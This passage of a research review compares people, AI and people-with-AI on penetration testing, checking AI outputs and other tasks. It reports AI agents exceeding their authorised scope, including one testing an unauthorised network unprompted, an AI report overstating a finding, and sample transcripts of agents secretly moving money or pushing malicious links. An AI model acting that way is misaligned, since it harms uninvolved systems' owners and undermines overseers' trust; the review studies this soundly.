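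To score the results, the researchers split each report into separate findings and checked them against recordings and logs. A finding earned 8 points for complete control of a machine or its main function, 5 for substantial unauthorised access, and 3, 2 or 1 for lesser weaknesses. Two experts independently rated the severity of all 128 distinct findings and agreed on 90% of them.

| Measure | Without AI (20 people) | With AI (20 people) | AI alone (one run) |
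|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Points per finding | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Found a weakness on an internal machine | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Out-of-scope actions per person or run | 0.4 | 25 | 73 |

The points per finding and the out-of-scope averages are calculated here from the paper's totals.

AI helped its users a lot. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both a higher score and more findings. People with AI averaged 9.4 serious findings (those worth 5 or 8 points), against 4.1 for people without it. Serious findings account for 78% of the difference in average scores.

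By score, though, this is another complementarity failure. The available uplift was about 49 points and the actual uplift 39, and at least half of the people with AI scored below the AI alone. Only the measure of depth favors the people with AI. The autonomous run kept finding weaknesses in one public web application, many of them minor, but never reached an internal machine. A client would want to know about those weaknesses, but would probably care more about whether an intruder could get from the website to the company's internal systems.

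### What people did with the AI

All 20 people with AI began by handing it the whole job. They then stepped in 1,131 times between them, anywhere from 8 to 182 times each. Two experts labelled each intervention by its purpose, and some had more than one:

- 48% steered the AI towards a target, a method or a next step.
- 22% restricted what it could do or stopped it.
- 17% gave it information.
- 17% approved something it had proposed.
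- 13% asked for a check, an explanation or an update.
- 4% corrected a mistake.

In about two-thirds of cases the AI carried on along the same path afterwards. In 31% it switched to a different one.

One participant's AI had stalled on the same web application that occupied the autonomous run. The participant switched it back to another application, and from there it reached the internal network. Twelve of the 13 people who got into the internal network with AI went through that other application. Another participant's AI concluded that it had run out of options, but the participant told it to keep looking and it found a way in. A third participant's AI reached much the same conclusion, and the participant stopped testing. That looks like over-reliance, since others with the same AI and an identical network got further.

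Other interventions depended on experience. One participant noticed that an attack was taking longer than it should and asked the AI to find out why. The AI diagnosed the problem, changed its approach and eventually gained full control of an internal machine.

People who intervened more often also scored higher (a correlation of 0.70), but this doesn't show that intervening raised their scores. Testers who had already gained access had more to direct, and the largest share of interventions came while they were extending that access. More than half of all interventions were replies to the AI when it had paused for input, so some of what people contributed may be easy to automate. A rule that the agent switch targets after an hour without progress might have got the autonomous run moving again, although it is harder to write a rule for when a stalled attack deserves more time.

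### Missed routes and unsupported claims

The highest individual score was 158, by someone working without AI, while the best score with AI was 135. That tester was exceptional, since the median score without AI was 13. But people without AI also made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, 11 of them serious. Two of the three unassisted people who reached the internal network went through its gateway. Nobody with AI succeeded that way, and only one person's AI tried, after being told to.

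People using the same model seem to have ended up taking the same route. A company that hires several testers to get different attacks may see less variety than it wanted if they all use one AI system. Still, the group with AI made 58 findings that the unassisted group didn't, so the loss of variety was far smaller than the gain in volume.

People with AI also made more claims that didn't hold up. The reviewers rejected 105 of their 411 candidate findings (26%), compared with 27 of 139 (19%) from people without AI. One AI-written report described a suspected flaw as an account takeover, though no account had been taken over. Another participant reporting the same suspected flaw had the AI state in the report that the attack was incomplete. The scores count only accepted findings, so they don't measure the work of sorting good claims from bad.

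### Actions outside the scope

The scores also leave out any effects on systems the testers were not authorised to touch. In a medical or phishing trial, researchers can mark an answer wrong and move on, but an attack on the wrong machine can harm someone who never agreed to the test. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) point out in *ScopeBench* that an AI agent that finds a real weakness on an out-of-scope machine has "at best found nothing and at worst committed a crime".

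In Yu's trial, 15 of the 20 people with AI went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. The group with AI took 505 out-of-scope actions in total, and the group without it took 8. Four people took 87% of the 505, but the difference in how many people went out of scope remains when they are excluded. The AI running alone took 73 out-of-scope actions, a higher count than 16 of the 20 people with AI had. AI therefore made people much more likely to go out of scope, though having a person involved probably reduced how often the AI did so.

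If the scoring had deducted about a fifth of a point for each out-of-scope action, the average person with AI would have overtaken the AI alone. At about 1.6 points each, people with AI would have lost their whole lead over people without it. A flat penalty is crude because it treats a scan of a neighbouring network as being as bad as a break-in, and the second figure depends heavily on the four people who took the most out-of-scope actions. Still, the ranking of all three depends on how heavily out-of-scope actions are penalised, and the published score doesn't penalise them.

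The overreach sometimes began with the AI and sometimes with the person. In one session, the AI found an unauthorised part of the network and started testing it without being told to. In another, it listed an out-of-scope network among several options, the participant picked it, and the AI treated the choice as permission. It continued after noting that the original scope didn't include that network. In the team's survey of practitioners, 26 of the 60 who usually give the AI a whole goal said the AI straying past scope or safety limits was one of their most frequent problems, compared with one of the 18 who use it only for small pieces of help.

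Models differ widely in how often they stay in scope. Caldwell and colleagues built 30 tasks whose goal an agent could reach only by breaking the stated scope, and ran eight models on them. The models stayed in scope in an estimated 34% to 87% of trials. These tasks are deliberately harsh, so ordinary tests should produce fewer violations. Differences in skill also didn't match differences in restraint. Claude Opus 4.8 was 10 percentage points more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks without a scope limit, but stayed in scope 36 points more often on tasks with one.

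### One run of one inexpensive model

The claim that people took the AI further than it could go alone rests on a single autonomous run, which failed to reach the internal network. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to reach it. If the AI alone had the same 65% chance of success, one run would still fail 35% of the time. Three failed runs would have been much stronger evidence, because at that success rate all three would fail only about 4% of the time.

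Agents do vary this much between attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in six of ten attempts and an earlier version in three. The autonomous run's score of 76 might also have been much higher or lower on another attempt.

The choice of model matters too. DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash in September as the smallest model in a new family. Franzen (2026) in VentureBeat gives its off-peak price as $0.60 per million tokens of output (a token is a few letters or a short word), and the AI cost only about $7.50 per participant. Despite its size and low price, the model had the top score on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym in DeepSeek's own comparison, according to Liu (2026) in Yicai (in Chinese).

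Stronger models can get deep into a network alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models that beat its hardest simulated network did so in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never beat it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also cautions that the researchers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The network also differed from the one in Yu's trial, so nobody knows how these models would have done there, or whether a person would have helped them.

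Better software around the same model might have been enough to close the gap. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested several agents and ten professionals on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. GPT-5 outscored five of the professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers designed for long security tests. It outscored two of them in OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex, and none in a simpler research agent. A version of ARTEMIS that combined other models beat nine of the ten. None of these agents went out of scope, but a researcher watched every session and could stop it, and the university's IT staff monitored the network.

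Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together make progress that is difficult for either alone. Their comparison of people with and without AI supports the claim about people well. The claim about AI is plausible for this model in this software, because in the logs people freed the AI from the kind of dead end that trapped it when it ran alone. This explains the AI's failure well, but nobody has repeated the autonomous run, so the failure may not be typical.

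### Reverse engineering without an AI-alone score

An earlier experiment on a related skill can't settle the question, because it had no AI-alone condition. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs to reverse engineer, one with help from models such as GPT-4o and one without. With AI, novices gained understanding about twice as fast, measured in rubric points per minute, which brought them level with the experts, while experts gained little from it. Three participants also reported a security flaw that didn't exist after the AI suggested it, and each spent more than three times as long as average on that piece of code.

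In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) later ran nine newer models alone on the same two programs, five times each. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both programs about as well as the ten best human performers, in roughly 11 minutes instead of 47 to 75. Participants in the first study had much older models, so these runs don't fill the gap in that study. The researchers also picked the ten best from all 48 participants, about half of whom had AI help on any given program, so this isn't a clean comparison with unassisted people.

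## People checking AI outputs for errors and unsafe behaviour

The penetration testers steered an AI while it worked. In many other settings, a person checks what an AI has already produced, to judge whether an answer is true, whether a plan is safe, or whether an AI agent did something it shouldn't have. This is the closest case to defensive monitoring, in which people search long records of a system's activity for signs of harm. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read an agent's step-by-step record missed small errors that mattered to the result.

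### How often people are right when the AI is wrong

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Most tested knowledge, reasoning, fact-finding or the reading of long documents. The 306 questions most like monitoring showed a transcript and asked whether the AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In one transcript, an agent handling payments secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. In another, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get its user to click a malicious link.

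OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer was taken as final. The human answer was the majority view of up to three paid online workers, from a pool of 420. The workers could search the internet and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively, so their score doesn't measure unassisted human performance. The researchers dropped 300 questions that were too easy for GPT-5-mini and used 40% of the rest to tune their methods, which left 952 for the test.

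On those questions, people scored 49.9% and GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%. One of the best rules for combining their answers used the human answer only when the people were confident and GPT-5-mini wasn't, and it scored 69.3%. The gain is about four questions, which could easily be chance. People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 85 questions, or 8.9%.

Shi and colleagues followed with a larger collection of 3,957 items from eight datasets, chosen for their relevance to AI safety. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a task or whether an AI's message was deceptive. In July and August 2026, 416 online workers gave 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Unassisted committees scored 62.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%.

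The two scores are close, but people and the AI often failed on different items. Some of the shares below are calculated from the published ones.

| | Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | Shi and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| Only the AI right | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Only the people right | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Neither right | 22.2% | 22.0% |
| **Perfect selector** | **77.8%** | **78.0%** |

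The perfect selector is an imaginary judge who sees both answers and always picks the right one if there is one. It fails only when both are wrong, so

perfect selector's score = AI-alone score + share of items that only the people got right

which for Sonnet is 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. In terms of the earlier identity, the selector raises q1 to 1 and leaves q0 as it is. No real method of choosing between the two answers can score higher, and matching it would take the answer key.

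The bound also counts lucky guesses, so a high bound doesn't establish that people have knowledge the AI lacks. About half of Shi's items had only two possible answers, and on those a coin flip would be right on half of the AI's errors. If every item had two answers, a perfect selector choosing between Sonnet's answers and coin flips would score about 83%, higher than one choosing between Sonnet's answers and the committees'.

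The pattern of disagreements is better evidence that they sometimes do. Among the household-robot tasks that specified the objects and actions, committees refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe ones that the committees accepted. The committees were partly more cautious, since they also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, but they would have corrected many more of Sonnet's answers than they spoiled. In Xu's transcripts, people noticed an AI trying to get a researcher's email address, and GPT-5-mini noticed suspicious links.

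The 8.9% and 12.7% figures don't estimate how often a person would catch an AI's mistake in ordinary use, because both studies selected particular kinds of tasks. Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI clearly outperformed laypeople. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which both people and AI made mistakes, and rejected datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more. One rejected task was spotting backdoors hidden in code, on which the model scored 95.8%, so a human checker would have far fewer errors to find.

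### What happened when raters saw the model's answers

Both teams also tested whether AI help made people better at checking. Xu and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, and then asked the raters for their own answers. They did this only for the questions on which the model was least confident, 122 of them in the test set. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while GPT-5-mini alone scored 37.7%.

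Most of that gain came from questions the model answered correctly, where raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a change that could be chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, because raters adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time even when its main answer was wrong. Raters' accuracy on those questions didn't fall, though, perhaps because the model's second suggestion was sometimes correct.

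Shi and colleagues adapted this method to discourage raters from defaulting to the model's top answer. In their version, called Top-N, Sonnet wrote its three most likely answers with a short reason for each. The interface shuffled the answers and hid the model's ranking and confidence, and the rater chose a final answer.

Their other method, iterative subtask delegation, used Gemini 3 Flash and gave the rater pieces of the problem:

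1. The model states the goal and splits the question into smaller ones, explaining why each matters.
2. It answers each smaller question several times. Its confidence is the share of those answers that agree.
3. The interface fills in the answers the model is confident about, which the rater can edit. The rater answers the others.
4. The model either splits unresolved questions further or combines all the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

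The first step includes explanations because an earlier version of the method in Xu's study got all 17 of the test's suspicious-behaviour questions wrong. GPT-5-mini had split the transcript with the gardening tutor into ten questions about gardening, none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

| Method | Model | Committee accuracy overall | On items the model got right | On items the model got wrong |
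|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-N | Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% → 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Subtask delegation | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% → 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

The models were right almost twice as often as they were wrong, so a modest gain on the items they got right offset a large loss on the items they got wrong, and overall accuracy barely moved. Committees using Top-N scored below Sonnet alone, but with subtask delegation they scored about a point above Gemini's 63.4%. This narrow complementarity depends on one dataset, which tests cultural knowledge. On the held-out test items, the committees led Gemini by 1.6 points overall but trailed it by about a point across the other seven datasets.

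The last column of the table matters most for someone monitoring an AI, because it covers the items on which a human check could prevent harm. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, unassisted committees gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time. That fell to 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with subtask delegation, so the share of dangerous plans that committees missed rose from about 10% to 19% and 15%, respectively. Only 11 people rated the whole robot dataset without assistance, so a few unusually careful raters could have made the fall look larger than it was.

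Raters who chose from a list of answers often had the right one available. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16% on a dataset about which of two AI replies a user had preferred. Subtask delegation often left raters little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks.

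One item shows how the help could mislead raters. A trading agent buys shares after repeated insider tips, then mentions the tips in a report to its manager but denies acting on them directly. The answer key labels the report honest because it discloses the tips, though the denial makes that label debatable. All three unassisted raters agreed with the key. The three assisted raters, who were given Top-N's arguments for each verdict, all called the report deceptive, but they reported less confidence on average than the unassisted raters.

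Shi and colleagues call their comparisons of assisted and unassisted raters observational. They ran each condition as a separate online study and can't show that participants were randomly assigned, so one group may have been more skilled than another. But a difference in skill wouldn't easily explain why assisted raters did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. Each method ran on only one model, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the methods from those of the models. The raters in both studies were online workers, and security analysts might defer less to the model, or know enough to correct more of its errors.

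*Human-AI Complementarity*, an earlier study by Google DeepMind researchers, found a similar effect when raters checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdict did worse than unassisted ones on sentences the model had misjudged. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence improved from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right and did no worse where it was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence stopped helping, and showing them the model's full output with its verdict and confidence lowered their overall accuracy. Rishub Jain had a leading role in this study and the two from 2026, so their findings aren't fully independent.

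*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested reviewers who checked court cases against a list of legal requirements. The AI outperformed unassisted reviewers on every requirement, but reviewers using the AI outperformed the AI alone on most of them. They caught most of its mistakes, though they accepted some.

### Why choosing by confidence fails

An organisation can collect a person's answer and the AI's answer separately, without showing the person the AI's answer, and then choose between them. The usual method is to use the AI's answer when its confidence is above some threshold and the person's answer otherwise. A security team could use the same rule to decide which alerts people see.

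Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a measure of confidence, a way of rescaling it and a pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each configuration after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better source, whether people or the AI. This comparison is demanding because nobody knows in advance which source will do better on a new task. On the held-out items, a simple rule that chose whichever source was more consistent was 67.9% accurate, compared with 67.0% for always using Sonnet. A perfect selector would have added about 12 points.

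Part of the problem is that the models are often confident when they are wrong. The standard measure here is AUROC, which *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68. In more than a quarter of random pairings of a right and a wrong answer from Sonnet, the wrong answer has at least as much confidence as the right one.

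Rescaling the confidence to match the model's true accuracy doesn't solve this. If a model reports 65% confidence in every answer and is right 65% of the time, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which answers to trust. Shi and colleagues also tried to predict errors from the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, but no method consistently beat the better single source.

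A model's confidence is more informative on some tasks than others. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), six models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.90. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) gives Sonnet 4.6 a score of 0.78 on a broad knowledge exam, ranging from 0.69 to 0.89 across subject areas. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests one reason for weak scores. On short factual questions, the stated confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B predicted whether it would decline to answer (about 0.74) much better than whether its answer was right (about 0.56).

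On Xu's suspicious-behaviour transcripts, every measure of GPT-5-mini's confidence scored about 0.50, no better than chance. Faulty labels may explain some of this. In the dataset that contributed most to the failure, the answer key marks an agent as suspicious only if its hidden task succeeded, so a model that confidently and correctly flags a failed sabotage attempt is marked wrong.

When the AI gets a question wrong, handing it to a person helps only if the person gets it right. GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 0.65 on questions that only the people got right and 0.52 on questions that nobody got right, so a low confidence threshold mostly picks out questions that are hard for everyone. Xu's routing sent people nine of the 85 questions where handing over would have helped, and even a threshold chosen with hindsight would have scored only 69.5%.

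Routing worked better in the DeepMind fact-checking study. Across 1,918 sentences, the AI scored 87.7% and the raters' majority vote scored 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the AI scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%. Using the human answer for only those 280 raised the total to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when raters also saw the search results and evidence. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, which probably inflates the result slightly. In Xu's study, people scored 35.2% by majority vote on the lowest-confidence questions and GPT-5-mini scored 37.7%, so giving all of those questions to people would have lowered the score.

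Another approach is to choose between people and the AI by type of question. Shi and colleagues turned the patterns from Xu's study into written rules, such as sending social manipulation to people and technical sabotage to the AI, and had GPT-5.4-mini apply them. On average, this scored about a point lower than using GPT-5.4-mini's answers throughout, a difference that could be chance. People's strengths on one collection of tasks apparently didn't carry over to the next.

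People's confidence is also a weak guide. In Shi's data, agreement among the three raters had an AUROC of 0.64. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers check code written by an AI agent, some of which had defects that the automatic tests didn't reveal. The programmers found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 they got wrong, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks they got right and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing defects they had found.

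## Why adding a person lowered the score in some studies and raised it in others

People in these studies diagnosed patients, sorted emails, attacked networks and checked the work of other AI systems. The table lists their scores with the conditions that might explain them. Where conditions differed, T marks the runs with people and A marks the runs with AI alone. Scores are comparable only within a row.

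| Participants and task | AI system and date | H | T | A | Who wrote the prompts | How the AI worked | Easy to check success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 physicians, diagnosis | GPT-4, late 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% | Physicians (T), researchers (A) | Chat | No |
| 92 physicians, treatment | GPT-4, November 2023 to April 2024 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | Physicians (T), researchers (A) | Chat | No |
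| 27 physicians, diagnosis, AI answering first | Custom GPT-4, December 2024 to January 2025 | 75% (another group) | 85% | 87% | Mostly researchers | Chat | No |
| 167 analysts, phishing emails | Microsoft agent, 2025 | 29.3 of 40 | 33.5 | 35.0 | Microsoft | Fixed verdicts | No |
| 43 teams, hacking contest | Claude models, late 2025 | Not measured | 25% (some teams may not have used AI) | 71% (best agent) | Contestants (T), developers (A) | Chat (T), command line (A) | Yes |
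| 40 testers, penetration test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 2026 | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 (one run) | Testers (T), researchers (A) | Command line | Partly |
| Online workers, checking AI outputs | Claude Sonnet 4.6, mid-2026 | 62.5% | 61.7% | 65.3% | Researchers | Suggested answers | No |
| Online workers, checking AI outputs | Gemini 3 Flash, mid-2026 | 62.5% | 64.5% | 63.4% | Researchers | Answered parts of each question | No |
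| 69 classroom participants, managing stock | Language model, published 2026 | 0.466 | 0.534 | 0.482 | Researchers | Suggested orders | Partly, as sales came in |

People with AI scored below the AI alone in every row except the last two. The two largest gaps were in the hacking contest and the 2024 diagnostic trial, where the AI alone had better prompts or tools than the AI that people used.

### Results pooled across experiments

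A handful of studies can't show which outcome is usual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They put the results on a common scale using Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

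People working with AI outscored people working alone (g = 0.64), but they scored below the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This second result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was stronger alone. The pair scored below the AI when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54) and above the person when the person was stronger (g = 0.46).

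In more than 95% of these set-ups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study, which used the same interface and participant pool for both, and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with it.

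The bird result means that people corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, since keeping all of its correct answers would have given them only 73% accuracy. On the hotel reviews, out of every 100 answers, people changed 4 more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The AI's accuracy can't explain the difference, because it was the same on both tasks.

The average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any one case, because results varied greatly between experiments. It is also probably a little too pessimistic, because both solo scores contain some luck and picking the higher one tends to pick the luckier one. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that most of the experiments came before today's leading language models and often used simple classifiers.

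Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, addressed that last objection by repeating the analysis for generative AI only, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again outscored people alone (g = 0.53) but scored below the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrank the shortfall to −0.20. The intervals for the old and new averages overlap, so the results don't show that the shortfall has grown, but it persists with generative AI.

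AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the new synthesis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The synthesis also excludes papers that haven't been peer reviewed, so it probably under-represents the newest models. A more important limit is that most studies still don't measure how the AI performs alone, so only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, include that score.

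### Why over-reliance alone can't push a pair below its AI

For tasks with right and wrong answers, the earlier accounting identity rearranges to

T − A = (1 − A)·q0 − A·(1 − q1)

The first part, (1 − A)·q0, is the gain from correcting the AI's errors, and the second, A·(1 − q1), is the loss from ending up wrong where the AI was right. Over-reliance can reduce the gain to zero, but someone who accepts every AI answer still scores exactly A. A pair can score below its AI only if the person fails to use some of the AI's correct answers, because they rejected them, never got the model to produce them, or ran out of time.

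A pair can fail to beat its AI because the person relies on it too much, and can do worse than the AI because the person relies on it too little or prompts it poorly. Errors that the person and the AI share limit how much the pair could gain, even if the person handled the AI's answers perfectly.

### How radiologists misweighed an AI's advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on under-reliance. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities on chest X-rays. Besides the X-ray, they sometimes saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019. In part of the experiment, each radiologist judged the same patients with and without the AI, with at least two weeks between readings.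 Five experienced chest radiologists provided the reference answers.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists in the study. Showing them its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Having the clinical history, which the AI never saw, cut their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. A statistical combination of their estimates and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

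To find out what went wrong, the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (log odds before seeing the AI)

The odds of an abnormality are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply those odds. An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and their own, but the radiologists gave an estimated weight of 0.26 to the AI's and 0.88 to their own. With a weight of 0.26, evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplies them by only about 1.8.

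The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they also counted the same evidence twice. The first mistake can't explain the whole result, because a radiologist who made only that one would adjust the estimate in the right direction, though not far enough, and would still benefit from the AI. To see the second mistake, suppose a radiologist sees nothing suspicious on an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 10%. The AI then reports 30%, which is above the usual rate for such patients, so the radiologist raises the estimate. But the AI read the same image, and its figure may be higher partly because of a shadow that the radiologist had already examined and dismissed.

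The data fit this account. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered them. The AI made their answers worse when it was uncertain and better when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers measured this pattern directly, but the exact weights are less certain because they depend on a model the team had not registered in advance, and individual radiologists varied. About 48% of them improved with the AI.

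*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows theoretically that an informative AI prediction can make decisions worse when people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know.

People can also underuse an AI without distrusting it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked online participants to judge whether statements were true and showed them GPT-4o's probabilities as advice. When GPT-4o was confident, participants would have done better by following it. They gave its predictions about the right weight but were too sure of their own judgement. Telling people how accurate the AI is might therefore help the radiologists more than these fact-checkers. The fact-checkers would also need to learn how often they were wrong. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) likewise finds that people hold on to their first assessments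 even though the AI is often more accurate.

### Accepting wrong advice

Researchers can measure over-reliance most cleanly by planting errors in the AI's suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion on 12 of the 40 cases. With the wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

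Bono's phishing trial found the same effect among security analysts, who missed far more of the planted malicious emails when they saw the agent's false verdicts. The online workers who saw Claude Sonnet's suggested answers also did much worse on the items Sonnet got wrong.

Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice. *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes an experiment in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of its label.

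Warning people and letting them check also doesn't seem to be enough. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, then let them research its answers online. Participants became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong. In a separate experiment with 192 people, reading GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it improved accuracy where GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

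### Failing to get the model's best answer

Poor elicitation has the weakest evidence of the four causes. To isolate it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to write their own prompts or to receive answers produced by an expert's prompt, with everything else the same. None of the main studies did this. In the 2024 diagnostic trial and the hacking contest, people chose how to prompt, so researchers can't use the chat logs to separate the effect of prompting from that of skill.

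The inventory experiment comes closest to testing why, because Baek and colleagues randomly varied how people contributed their knowledge. In one version, participants saw the AI's suggested order each round and placed the final order themselves. In the other, the AI placed the orders, and participants could write it instructions every four rounds. The AI alone scored 0.482. The score was higher when participants placed the orders (0.534) and slightly lower when they could only write instructions (0.464).

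Participants in both versions noticed similar things, such as jumps in demand and seasonal changes, but their knowledge helped less when they gave it as written instructions. Some of the difference may be because participants who wrote instructions had fewer chances to act. Baek and colleagues expect that a stronger model or a better way of giving instructions could narrow the gap.

### Errors that people and the AI share

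A person can correct an AI only on items where the AI is wrong and the person is right. The two studies of people checking AI outputs give a rough estimate of how often that happens. People were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 8.9% of Xu's items, compared with the 15.5% expected if their errors had been unrelated. On Shi's items, the figures for Claude Sonnet were 12.7% and 21.7%.

Shared errors therefore removed more than 40% of the opportunities for people to correct the AI. If the errors had been unrelated, always choosing the better of the person's and the AI's answers would have scored about 84% in one study and 87% in the other, instead of 78% in both. Some of the shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer keys, which mark both the person and the AI wrong, so the true loss could be smaller.

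Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out how much shared error a person can afford. They consider a forecaster who doesn't know exactly how good the AI is and wants to be sure that using it will help. In their basic model, that is possible only if

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is error)

Here γ is the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If error makes up 80% of the variance in someone's forecasts, they can tolerate a γ of up to 0.8δ. If it makes up only 20%, as it might for a better forecaster, the limit is 0.2δ. So people with more expertise to contribute have less reason to use an AI that makes the same mistakes they do.

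On real forecasting and social-science questions, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Asking the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. Their condition concerns beating the person alone, an easier standard than complementarity.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models when a person and an AI together do better than either alone, when they do worse, and when the AI should decide alone. In the model, this depends on how capable the AI is and how much its evidence overlaps with the person's.

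### What the successful pairs had in common

In the inventory experiment, people and the AI scored about the same working alone (0.466 and 0.482), but they made different mistakes. For one product, some orders never arrived, but the standard ordering formula kept counting them as on their way. The AI didn't always detect this, while participants did and ordered more. For a blazer, participants ordered less than the AI suggested in summer and more as autumn approached. They could also see stock and sales after every round, so they could soon spot a bad decision.

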